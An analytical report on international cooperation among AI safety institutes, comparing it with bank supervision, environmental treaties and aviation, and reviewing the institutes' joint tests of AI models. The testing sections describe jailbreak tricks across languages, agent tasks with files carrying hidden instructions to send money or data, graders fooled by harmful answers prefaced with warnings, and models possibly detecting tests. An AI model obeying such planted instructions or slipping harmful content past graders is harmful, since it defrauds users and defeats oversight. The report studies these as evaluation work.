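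Part of the explanation is that many people aren't purely self-interested, which the model with governments that care a little about each other already allows for. But a fixed weight on others' welfare describes these delegates badly, because they reacted to what the other groups had done. For every point by which their group's average had exceeded the society's, delegates cut their own contribution by about 0.83 points in the next period. For every point by which it had fallen short, they added only about 0.52. If delegates cut back faster than they catch up, the society's contributions will gradually fall, even if nobody wants to exploit anyone.

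A reciprocal mandate that requires an institute to match its partner's recent effort could produce the same drift, especially if each institute sees its own work more clearly than its partner's. The reciprocal clause in the two-country model depends on the terms of the partner's mandate, not on last year's effort, so a year of low effort would not set off a decline.

Repetition may also have helped. A delegate with no concern for outsiders might contribute early in the hope that other groups would do the same. The experiment can't separate this motive from fairness, but the difference would matter for institutes. A government motivated by fairness would keep cooperating if its partner became less useful, while one that cooperates only for future returns would stop when it no longer expected any.

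### What the games leave open for ministries

A delegate in Pittsburgh gained only about 40 cents by exploiting her group, and the Munich students earned an average of €22 for nearly two hours. People may well give up such small sums to be fair and still behave differently when a national industry is at stake. The stakes were higher in the climate experiment, at €40 per game, and representatives there were less cooperative than individuals. But its games also differed from the others in so many other ways that the stakes may have had nothing to do with the result.

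Contributions fell over 18 periods in the Munich experiment, while groups with representatives in the climate game tended to reach their target more often by the third game, though this trend was not statistically significant. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show where behaviour would settle, which matters because institutes deal with each other for years.

*How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?* reports that legislators played more cooperatively and more consistently than undergraduates, and responded less to the social features of the game. If officials resemble these legislators, experiments with students may understate how much officials cooperate and overstate how much being watched affects them.

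The larger difference is that these experiments study elected delegates, whereas an institute is an appointed agency. Tavoni and Winkler describe a chain of delegation from voters to legislators, the head of government, ministers and finally civil servants. The experiments cover the link between voters and the people they elect, while an institute's staff are at the other end of the chain. They don't face re-election, and they have professional standards and careers of their own. That could free them to help foreigners, but could also make ministers reluctant to let them. In an experiment by Woon (2014), people preferred to keep electoral control over their agents, or to decide for themselves, even though unaccountable agents would have brought them higher expected payoffs.

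Players in Munich also learned after every period exactly how much each group had contributed, and the delegates' willingness to contribute depended heavily on seeing others contribute. Governments see much less of one another's testing, so the laboratory results probably apply better to published tests than to secret ones.

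## Bank supervisors, environmental assessors and aviation authorities with cross-border duties

Officials in several other fields already make decisions that affect foreigners as well as their own citizens, and far more is at stake than the €40 in the climate game. Three groups are similar enough to the institutes to be useful comparisons: bank supervisors, the authorities that assess large building projects for environmental harm, and the authorities that certify aircraft. Bank supervision has the best data, because economists have measured how foreigners' share in a bank affects what its supervisor does.

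### Why a home supervisor waits

When a bank is weak, its supervisor can close it or let it carry on in the hope that it recovers. *Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2014) models this choice. In its example, scaled up to a bank with €100 of assets, depositors have put in €90 and shareholders €10. If the supervisor closes the bank today, everybody gets their money back. If she waits, the assets may grow to €108.50 or become worthless. If they become worthless, the bank's failure does another €50 of damage to borrowers and the rest of the economy.

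Shareholders receive all of the €8.50 gain from waiting, while other people bear most of the €150 loss. A supervisor closes the bank once the chance of failure exceeds G / (G + L), where G is the gain and L the loss that she counts. This threshold is 5.4% if she counts everyone's gains and losses, but it may differ if she counts only those of her own country's residents.

| What foreigners hold | Gain counted | Loss counted | Supervisor closes the bank when p exceeds |
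|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €8.50 | €150 | 5.4% |
| Half the deposits | €8.50 | €105 | 7.5% |
| Half the assets (loans to foreign borrowers) | €8.50 | €125 | 6.4% |
| Half the shares | €4.25 | €145 | 2.8% |
| Half of all three | €4.25 | €75 | 5.4% |

Foreign depositors and borrowers make the supervisor too lenient, and foreign shareholders make her too strict. The distortion comes from a mismatch between foreigners' shares of the gains and the losses, so a supervisor who ignores foreigners completely still makes the efficient decision if those shares are equal. Giving some weight to foreign interests reduces the distortion. With half the deposits abroad, a supervisor who gave foreign depositors a weight of one half would close the bank at 6.25% instead of 7.5%.

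The home state of an AI developer is in a similar position to the supervisor of a bank with foreign depositors. Most of the profits and jobs are at home, while many of the people a faulty model could harm are abroad, so its institute has a reason to be lenient. A host state without developers has the opposite bias, because it suffers harm from the model and receives little of the profit. The comparison isn't exact, since users in the host state also benefit from the model, so their government has a reason not to be too strict.

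### What supervisors did in the financial crisis

Beck and colleagues tested the prediction on 55 European and American banks from 15 countries. Authorities had intervened in each bank between 2007 and 2009. The study measured how unhealthy each bank had become by the price of its credit default swaps three days before the intervention. A credit default swap insures a lender against the bank's failure to repay its debts. A high price suggests that the supervisor had waited a long time to intervene.

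The average price of insuring a bank's debt by the time its government stepped in was about 4.2% of the insured debt per year, with a range of 0.5% to 36%. After adjusting for the bank's size, state ownership and whether the intervention came after Lehman Brothers collapsed, each additional percentage point of foreign deposits or assets was associated with a 0.8% to 1.3% higher price, and each additional point of foreign shareholding with a 0.8% to 1.0% lower price. At those rates, a bank with 30 points more of its deposits abroad would have been between a quarter and a half more expensive to insure.

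These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Without the adjustments, the correlations have the predicted signs but could easily be due to chance. The sample also mixes different kinds of intervention. BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole had the lowest prices, but they received capital under a French scheme for all the country's largest banks, so we can learn little from them about when a supervisor intervenes in a failing bank. Washington Mutual had one of the highest prices although nearly all its business was American, so supervisors can also be late for reasons unrelated to foreigners.

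Beck and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Markets might have expected some rescues, but the change in price over the last four weeks was unrelated to the foreign shares. To check whether the choice of sample was driving the result, they added 40 banks that had needed no intervention, and the estimates hardly changed.

The three big Icelandic banks fit the theory best. They held large foreign deposits and assets, but their shareholders were almost all Icelandic. They also collected many deposits through branches, which the bank's home country supervises, rather than subsidiaries, which are separate companies that the host country supervises. Host-country supervisors therefore had little information and even less power to act.

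### Agreements between supervisors

Bank supervisors tried to address this problem long before 2008. The Basel Concordat, a 1975 set of principles, recognised that supervisors of an international bank need good working relationships. According to the *Online Appendix for "The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision"*, the core of later guidance was a regular flow of information and ways for supervisors to trust each other with confidential material. The AI safety institutes' agreements have much the same content.

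Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, collected agreements among 93 countries, which make 4,278 possible pairs, from 1995 to 2013. They distinguish four levels:

- a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and inspecting banks on site;
- a college, in which the supervisors of one bank meet;
- a memorandum on managing a crisis and dealing with a failed bank;
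- a common supervisor.

By 2013, only 522 pairs, about 12%, had any agreement. Among the 441 pairs with an identifiable type of agreement, 142 shared only information and inspections, and 28 had a common supervisor.

The study uses data on 197 international banks to test whether agreements help. For each bank, it calculates the share of foreign subsidiaries, weighted by assets, in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with the bank's home supervisor. It compares this share with the bank's Z-score, which is the sum of its return on assets and its equity-to-assets ratio, divided by the volatility of its returns. A higher score means the bank is further from insolvency. Because the study compares each bank with its own average over the years, permanent differences between banks can't explain the results.

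In the working-paper version, a typical increase in coverage (one standard deviation, or about 45 percentage points) is associated with a 24% higher Z-score. The figure is 53% for the smaller half of the banks, while the study found no benefit for the larger half. The smaller banks' profits became less volatile, but their capital and profitability didn't change significantly. This makes sense if supervisors mainly learned about risky lending abroad, which is hard to see from a distance, whereas international rules already covered capital.

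Banks better covered by agreements might have been safer anyway, perhaps because careful governments sign more of them. To address this, Beck and colleagues predict agreements from how similarly two countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which an individual bank can hardly influence. The estimated effect is still positive but falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and they don't claim to have proved causation. Their data on how intensively supervisors cooperated are also rough, and they assume there is no agreement between the 880 country pairs for which they found no information about one.

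The most discouraging finding for the institutes is that cooperation showed no effect at large banks. The paper suggests that complexity is the reason, since cooperation also fails to help banks with many subsidiaries, and a summary on VoxEU points out that the largest banks pose the greatest risk to financial stability. The leading AI models are much more like large, complex banks than small ones. Agreements worked better when supervisors on both sides were strict and when licensed outsiders had to audit the accounts. Sharing information therefore seems to be more useful when somebody independent has checked it and the recipient can act on it.

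A small number of agreements can be the right number. Beck and Wagner (2014), in *Supranational Supervision*, argue that common supervision is worthwhile when a bank failure would do a lot of damage abroad and the countries face similar costs from failures. Actual agreements fit this pattern, since pairs of countries with large spillovers were more likely to cooperate, and to do so closely, while pairs with different preferences, laws or institutions were less likely to. Governments therefore voluntarily achieved some of the joint gain.

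But two countries that cooperate can harm a third. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, studied 268 agreements and found that banking groups moved lending and risk into subsidiaries in countries that the agreements didn't cover. On average, this distorted a country's foreign lending by 21%, and more where supervision was weak. In an earlier version, *Cooperation externalities* (2022), they estimated that countries were 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate than if they had counted the effects on third countries. If AI developers behaved like these banks, they might respond to closer cooperation between the British and American institutes by trying out riskier products in countries with no institute. The gain to the two partners would then be larger than the net gain to all countries.

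### How the Fortis agreement broke up

The break-up of Fortis, a group with its main banking businesses in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, tested whether governments would keep earlier promises in an emergency. In June 2008 the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of all EU countries had put into effect a memorandum on cross-border crises. It called for minimising the countries' combined cost and sharing any public spending fairly, but it wasn't legally binding and didn't specify how much each country would pay.

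Relations between the Belgian and Dutch supervisors were already poor. They had argued over which of them should take the lead after Fortis joined in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007. By late September 2008 customers were withdrawing their money, and Fortis expected to be €30 billion short when markets opened on Monday 29 September.

New Bagehot Project's *Belgium*, a case study of the rescue, reports that on 29 September the governments announced a joint injection of €11.2 billion, with €4.7 billion from Belgium, €4 billion from the Netherlands and €2.5 billion from Luxembourg. Each government put its money into the part of the bank in its own country, so even the joint plan had no common fund. Withdrawals continued. On 3 October the Netherlands abandoned the plan and nationalised all of Fortis's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Two days later Belgium bought nearly all the rest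 of the Belgian bank for a further €4.7 billion and agreed to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas.

The joint plan had lasted four days. The Dutch government spent more than four times what it had promised, though it also got far more for it, so it can't have wanted only to save money. The Dutch prime minister said that most of the group's problems were in the Belgian bank and that he wanted to insulate the Dutch part. That was reasonable from a Dutch point of view, but it left Belgium with the weaker part and two days to find a buyer.

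The plan was already failing before the Netherlands left, and Belgian law did not let the government impose losses on shareholders or creditors, so the break-up is not clear evidence of national selfishness. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry blamed both countries for acting extremely late and paying too much. Nobody knows whether a lasting joint rescue would have cost less.

Still, the written promise didn't keep the governments cooperating once their interests diverged. The Basel Committee's *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2009) gives two basic reasons why countries deal with failing banks separately: law and public money are national, and there is no international framework for sharing the costs. Beck and colleagues, citing people involved in the Fortis talks, add that cooperation finally broke down when finance ministers took part. An AI safety institute's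 promise to share a warning could fail in the same way if ministers take over when a model turns out to be dangerous.

### The European Central Bank takes over

In a May 2012 version of their paper, Beck and colleagues listed why European governments had rejected a common supervisor: banks were too important to hand over, rescues used taxpayers' money, and a new institution would need a new treaty. A month later, euro-area leaders agreed to create one anyway. They avoided a new treaty by giving the job to the European Central Bank (ECB), which began supervising the largest banks, about 120 of them, in November 2014. National supervisors kept day-to-day responsibility for the rest.

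The main reason was the debt crisis, more than Fortis. Governments had borrowed heavily to rescue banks, and the banks held large amounts of those governments' debt, so trouble for either made the other's worse. The leaders wanted their common rescue fund to be able to put money directly into banks, but the countries likely to pay for it would not accept that while each government still supervised its own banks. Beck and colleagues explain that a shared currency also increases spillovers, because members can't print money to support their banks and each has an interest in passing the costs on to their shared central bank.

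*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that the ECB was stricter than national supervisors, requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to the same firm and ending the favourable treatment that national supervisors had given larger banks. But the banks' risk estimates became somewhat less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB didn't supervise directly. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) found that the large banks had already cut lending more than others before the ECB took over.

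A common authority can therefore remove national favouritism, but it loses some local knowledge and shifts some risk to areas beyond its authority. The euro countries accepted this after a crisis that threatened their currency, and they already had a common central bank, court and law. The Network's members have none of these in common.

### Environmental assessment under the Espoo Convention

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 United Nations treaty, makes cross-border duties legally binding. It covers projects such as nuclear plants, refineries, large dams and motorways that are likely to do significant environmental harm in another member country. It has been in force since 1997, and its members are mostly European countries but include Canada and the EU. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

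1. The country planning the project must notify the countries it may affect as early as possible, and no later than it tells its own public.
2. If a notified country wants to take part, the planning country must assess the harm there too, before it approves the project. People in the affected areas abroad must have the same chance to comment as local residents.
3. The governments must discuss alternatives and ways of reducing the harm.
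4. The planning country then decides. It must take due account of the comments and the discussions, and send the other governments its decision with reasons.

No institute's mandate includes anything as demanding as the first two steps. However, the affected country has no veto, and the planning country initially judges whether significant harm abroad is likely. A country that has not been notified can ask for discussions and, if the two governments disagree, for an expert inquiry.

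The case of Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear plant, showed the weakness in that initial judgment. The British government approved the plant in March 2013 without notifying other countries, because it thought an accident serious enough to affect them was too unlikely to require notice. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, argued in the English courts that Britain should have consulted the Irish public, but it lost in the Court of Appeal in 2014.

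The treaty's Implementation Committee, which examines whether members comply, reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. It found that nobody could rule out significant harm abroad from a major accident, so Britain had broken its duty to notify. In 2017 the committee asked Britain to consider pausing work until it knew whether other countries wanted a notification, but construction continued. The treaty's members endorsed the finding in 2019, six years after the approval.

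A government that decides for itself whether to mention a small chance of disaster will often choose not to. A duty to warn about AI models would have the same problem, because nobody can estimate well how likely the worst risks are.

Other disputes followed a similar course. In 2008 the members found that Ukraine had breached the treaty by building a shipping canal through the Danube delta near Romania, and issued a formal caution. In 2019 they found that Belarus had not adequately justified its choice of a site near the Lithuanian border for a nuclear plant. The plant started producing electricity the following year. The treaty is stronger than these cases suggest, because the committee sees mainly disputes, while governments notify each other of many ordinary projects without trouble. The treaty seems to make consultation routine when it demands little of governments, but to have little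 force once a government has committed itself to an expensive project.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

When an aircraft flies to another country, that country has to accept that it is safe. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates as long as they were issued under rules that meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

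Under an agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the manufacturer's home authority examines a new aircraft design in full. The other authority then validates that work, concentrating on new or particularly important features, and issues its own certificate. This avoids much duplicated testing, but the second authority has to trust the first about everything it doesn't examine itself.

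ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, and working procedures for licensing and for correcting faults. ICAO publishes the scores and flags the most serious concerns. It can't impose fines, but other governments can act on the results. In 2015 ICAO flagged a serious concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating after its own review. ICAO lifted its concern in 2017, after Thailand had reorganised its aviation authority and recertified its international airlines.

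The audits cover aviation authorities rather than individual aircraft, so they were unlikely to catch the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. Software on this aircraft could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. A panel with experts from nine other aviation authorities later found that the FAA hadn't known enough about the software.

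China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The European authority, EASA, followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. This order fits the theory that home supervisors are lenient, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because the FAA said it was waiting for data linking the two crashes, and no authority had grounded the aircraft after the first.

EASA then stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. It insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself, reviewed parts of the flight controls beyond the faulty software and carried out its own test flights. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021, with some requirements of its own. The agreement between the two authorities survived, but EASA trusted the FAA less and said it would examine later American designs more independently. EASA could make this change because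 it had its own engineers and could keep the aircraft out of European airspace until it was satisfied.

### When a foreign duty has force

| | Bank supervision | Environmental assessment | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Depositors and borrowers in several countries, and often taxpayers | Neighbouring countries as well as local residents | Passengers and crews from many countries, and the manufacturer's sales |
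| Can others see a breach? | Usually only when the bank is close to failing | A missing notification is easy to see, but a bad risk estimate isn't | Audits reveal a weak authority, but a missed fault may show only after a crash |
| What happens after a breach | Loss of trust, and separate national action | A public finding, sometimes with a caution | Flight restrictions, groundings and independent checks |
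| Can the affected country refuse access? | It can refuse a subsidiary, but within the EU it normally can't refuse a branch | It can't keep out pollution | Yes |

Espoo's duty to notify has the clearest legal wording of these duties, but it did not stop a government that wanted to go ahead. Aviation has a stronger sanction, because when an authority loses other countries' trust, its own airlines and manufacturers lose business. The threat to refuse access is credible because refusing protects the country that does it as well as punishing the other. In the ten-country example, by contrast, the remaining countries would have had to harm themselves to punish one that left.

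Access is probably only part of the explanation. Plane crashes are public and frighten customers, so airlines and manufacturers themselves have reason to want strict certification. But a bank's weak loans can stay hidden for years, and a nuclear plant may run for its whole life without an accident.

### How AI differs

The United States and China are the home states of most leading AI models. Aircraft manufacturing is also concentrated, but the United States needs Europe to accept Boeing aircraft and Europe needs the United States to accept Airbus ones, so each can retaliate in kind if the other breaches its duties. Britain and Kenya have no comparable product to withhold from American testing in response to a breach. The EU can close a large market to a model, but smaller host states have much less influence.

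Refusing access also protects a country less from AI models than from aircraft. A grounded aircraft can't hurt anybody in the country that grounded it, but a criminal abroad can use a banned AI model to attack a hospital's computers there. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, such as GLM-5.2. For these risks, a host state is more like a country downwind of a power station, which can't keep the pollution out, than like EASA.

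AI developers also release models much faster than manufacturers release aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX about five years before the FAA granted it, which gave other authorities time to ask questions. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before its public release. An Espoo-style consultation, with time for a foreign government to reply and its public to comment, could easily take longer than an AI model stays new.

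Outsiders also have less evidence about AI than about banks or aviation. Banks publish accounts, and investors price their debt daily. Plane crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders. A government that suffers a cyberattack may never find out which AI model helped the attackers, or whether an institute abroad had already found that capability in a test. The model of supervisors who exchange unverifiable messages therefore fits AI better than it fits aviation.

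Finally, AI institutes don't yet have settled test methods, whereas aviation authorities start from detailed standards that engineers have revised over decades of accidents, and bank supervisors share common definitions of capital. When an AI institute finds no dangerous ability in a model, the model may be safe, or the test may have been too weak to detect the danger. Auditors like ICAO's could check whether an institute had enough staff and followed its own procedures, but they couldn't yet compare its tests with a standard that experts agree is good enough.

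## The institutes' joint tests of AI models

A government can rely on a foreign test result only if its own institute would have got roughly the same one. The Network's members have studied this in three joint exercises since November 2024, mostly using models that anyone could download. They mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so the exercises provide more evidence about testing methods than about any model's safety.

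### Three institutes, one model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot, which took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that newer models have long since overtaken. They used public question sets. The best models of the time had already nearly mastered two of these, but this mattered little because the pilot was a trial of the testing process.

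| Institute | Score on school maths problems (GSM8K) | Score on reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The maths scores differed because of small details in the test programs. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. A program then extracted the answer from the text. Such a program marks a correct solution as wrong if it cuts the model off too early or takes a number from the middle of the reasoning. By comparing their code and the full transcripts, the institutes traced the gap to how the programs extracted answers and how much text they let the model write. The corrections removed about six in ten of the errors in Singapore's first result.

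Suppose that a host state restricts any model that scores 95% or more on a test of some dangerous skill, and that the scores on that test were like these. The state would have cleared the model on Singapore's first result and restricted it on the corrected one. Even after the corrections, the British score is just below the threshold and the American score is above it, although the British margin of error, 0.6 points, includes the threshold. A host state that received only the number 89.9 could not have known that anything was wrong. Such an error is also dangerous because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

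The reading scores differed because the institutes chose different, legitimate ways to prompt the model. The British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore's gave it four examples. The American institute had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than in the British test. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get and the American score to what a determined user would get, so either could be the right figure, depending on what a government wants to know.

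Working alone, the American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Native speakers took part in the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led its main part, which tested whether models' safeguards hold in different languages. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated questions on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin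 and Telugu.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model graded the answers, and the institutes then had people grade them. By the human grades, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though privacy safeguards were weaker in English.

Tricks worked much better in some languages than in others. In tests by Japan's institute, they succeeded against the weaker model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japan's figure implies that the model resisted only 36% of the Japanese tricks, whereas in Singapore's run its answers to them were acceptable about half the time. Japan had set out to check whether the computers on which the model ran affected the results, but this gap may have little to do with them, because people graded Singapore's run and Japan relied on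 automated grading.

The automated grader was often too lenient. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Japan's institute looked more closely at 400 answers from each model. The grader had accepted 40 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable from one model, and 19 of the 30 from the other. A typical miss was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

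Human graders disagreed with each other as well. When the models gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English grader did not. But more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model's answers really were different.

Because national laws differ, the same answer to some questions could be acceptable in one country but not another. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One question was meant to tempt the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A model that supplied the poem would fail the test as designed without infringing copyright in Canada. Better software can't remove such legal differences,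 so even two institutes with identical methods would sometimes need separate results.

Britain led a smaller part of the exercise, on hacking skills. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Britain ran Mistral Large on a public set of 40 hacking tasks called Cybench and on 13,000 questions from an internal French test, with ten attempts at each. France had therefore let Britain use one of its own tests, which goes a little further than sharing a finished report. This time the members agreed on software and instructions before they started, and found that this saved time later.

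### AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Every Network member except the United States took part, though the hacking tests used an American version of Cybench.

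Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the model to read a file containing hidden instructions to send money or data to a stranger. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. Automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of answers, more often than in the earlier exercise.

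Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests on two other models. They varied one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Randomness of the model's output ("temperature") raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | One model's average fell by 39%, while the other's hardly changed |
| Limit on the amount of text doubled | Almost none |
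| Harder set of tasks (Cybench) instead of an easier one (Intercode) | From 57–68% to 8–11% |
| Wrong file name in the instructions for one task | Four of ten attempts at that task failed |

Korea's institute had varied the same temperature setting in the fraud and leakage tests, on a different model, and found no significant effect. The limit on text changed the maths scores in the pilot but hardly affected the hacking scores. An institute therefore can't learn once and for all which settings are harmless, so it has to know all of them and probably has to rerun part of the test.

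The Singaporean and Korean institutes took this further in June 2026 with a joint test described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They agreed on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks and on how to grade them, but each built its own test environment to see whether that changed the findings. In the Korean environment, for instance, the AI agent had to decide to ask the simulated user a question, whereas in the Singaporean one the agent and the user took turns. None of the three AI agents tested did everything correctly and safely. Building a second environment duplicated some work, but without it neither institute could tell whether it was measuring the AI agent or its own software.

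### Testing together before release

None of this required an institute to show its partner a fault in an unreleased model. The closest precedent is from late 2024, when the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. They published joint reports in November and December. Each institute ran its own tests, and together these covered biology, hacking and software development. This was an early but partial division of labour, since both institutes tested hacking skills, using different sets of tasks.

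The developers gave both institutes access to the model, so neither relied on the other to assess it. The tests didn't include the harder case, in which a home institute finds a serious fault in a model its partner can't examine. The two institutes have since worked together on methods, including a joint paper on how to analyse test logs.

### The first common guidance

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the Network's first best-practice document, and it addresses much of what went wrong in the exercises. It covers the simplest kind of test, in which an evaluator puts an existing set of questions to a model and software grades the answers. Its main recommendations are these:

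- Decide what the test is for, and exactly what it measures, before running it.
- Divide the questions into three separate groups: a handful for trying things out, about 70–80% for improving the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. Otherwise evaluators can tune the test to its own questions and report a score that is too high.
- Grade every model's answers by the same criteria, and check a sample of the automated grades against human judgment.
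- Record the version of the model, the company hosting it, the settings and the code, and keep complete logs.
- Report the margin of error.

These rules would have made the fault in Singapore's maths score easier to find, but they would not have removed the gap in the reading scores. The document calls for grading to be the same everywhere, while letting evaluators vary their instructions to the model according to the purpose of the test. The British 73.3 and the American 82.7 could therefore both comply, as long as each institute explained its choices. This flexibility is scientifically sensible, but a foreign government would still have to read the explanation before using the score.

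The document doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, how a model tends to behave, and whether it helps people do something they couldn't do with an internet search. Many of its practices would also apply to tests of AI agents, but the Zero Energy test and SecureBio's work on safeguards fall outside its scope. A host state would most want to be able to accept these kinds of results. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points to another gap, since people mostly use applications built on top of a model, and these may behave differently from the model itself.

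Some questions remain open even for simple tests. NAAIMES does not settle which steps an evaluator with little money may skip, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model has detected that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. AISI says the members will turn to AI agents next.

The guidance is voluntary and commits no government to accept another's results. But even a selfish government has a reason to help write it, because common measurements are complements in the sense of the two-country model. The American centre, for example, hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus reflected much of the centre's own work, and that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

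### Savings and total effort

The exercises avoided some duplication. Singapore ran the main multilingual tests once for all nine participants, and institutes with native speakers graded the answers. If each participant had translated and run the whole set itself, they would have done most of the same work nine times. Few would have done so, however, so the real saving is much smaller.

Neither the account of the pilot nor the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary of the Paris exercise gives costs or staff hours, and the claim that common software saved time is not quantified. The full reports name 46 contributors to the multilingual exercise and 70 to the one on AI agents, but each contributor could have worked for a week or for six months. Australia also drew on five outside research groups for the multilingual exercise, according to the Department of Industry, Science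 and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The exercises provide almost no evidence about whether the institutes do enough testing in total. Judging that would require knowing how much testing each institute would have done alone and how much harm an extra test prevents. The division of work also provides little evidence of generosity. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers, Japan the Japanese ones and Korea the Korean ones. Canada took Cantonese, which is among the ten languages most spoken in Canadian homes. An institute with a cross-border weight of zero would have made the same choices. Singapore did more for others by running the tests in every language, but leading the work probably also gave it experience and a say in the common methods, so its weight could be zero too.

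The joint exercises look like an improvement on doing nothing, because the institutes joined voluntarily and presumably expected to benefit. The same reasoning would apply to a programme half the size, so it doesn't show that the exercises meet even the weaker standard of efficiency, under which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A further agreement might still benefit all the institutes.

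The exercises are weakest as evidence about sharing sensitive findings. A partner that doubts a result for an open model can download the model and repeat the test, so the exercises didn't involve reports that partners can't verify because only the home institute has access to the model.

Even with open models, the institutes did not disclose which model received which scores. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but report the scores as those of "Model A" and "Model B". In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, but a clinic in Nairobi choosing between them could not learn from the published report which one scored higher.

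## Access to American models for foreign institutes in 2026

Anyone could download most of the models in the joint exercises, so the institutes did not need permission to test them. The most capable American models run only on computers their developers control. A foreign institute can test these models before release only if the developer agrees. In 2026, the American government also intervened twice in what developers could share abroad.

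### Export controls in June, a request in September

In the first intervention, which had legal force, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls in mid-June on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that officials had heard from Amazon about a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers. Anthropic responded by restricting access for all users, including Americans. By 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had received both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

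AISI did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations had access. In a published letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI confirmed that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

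Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It announced that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ* from enikos.gr.

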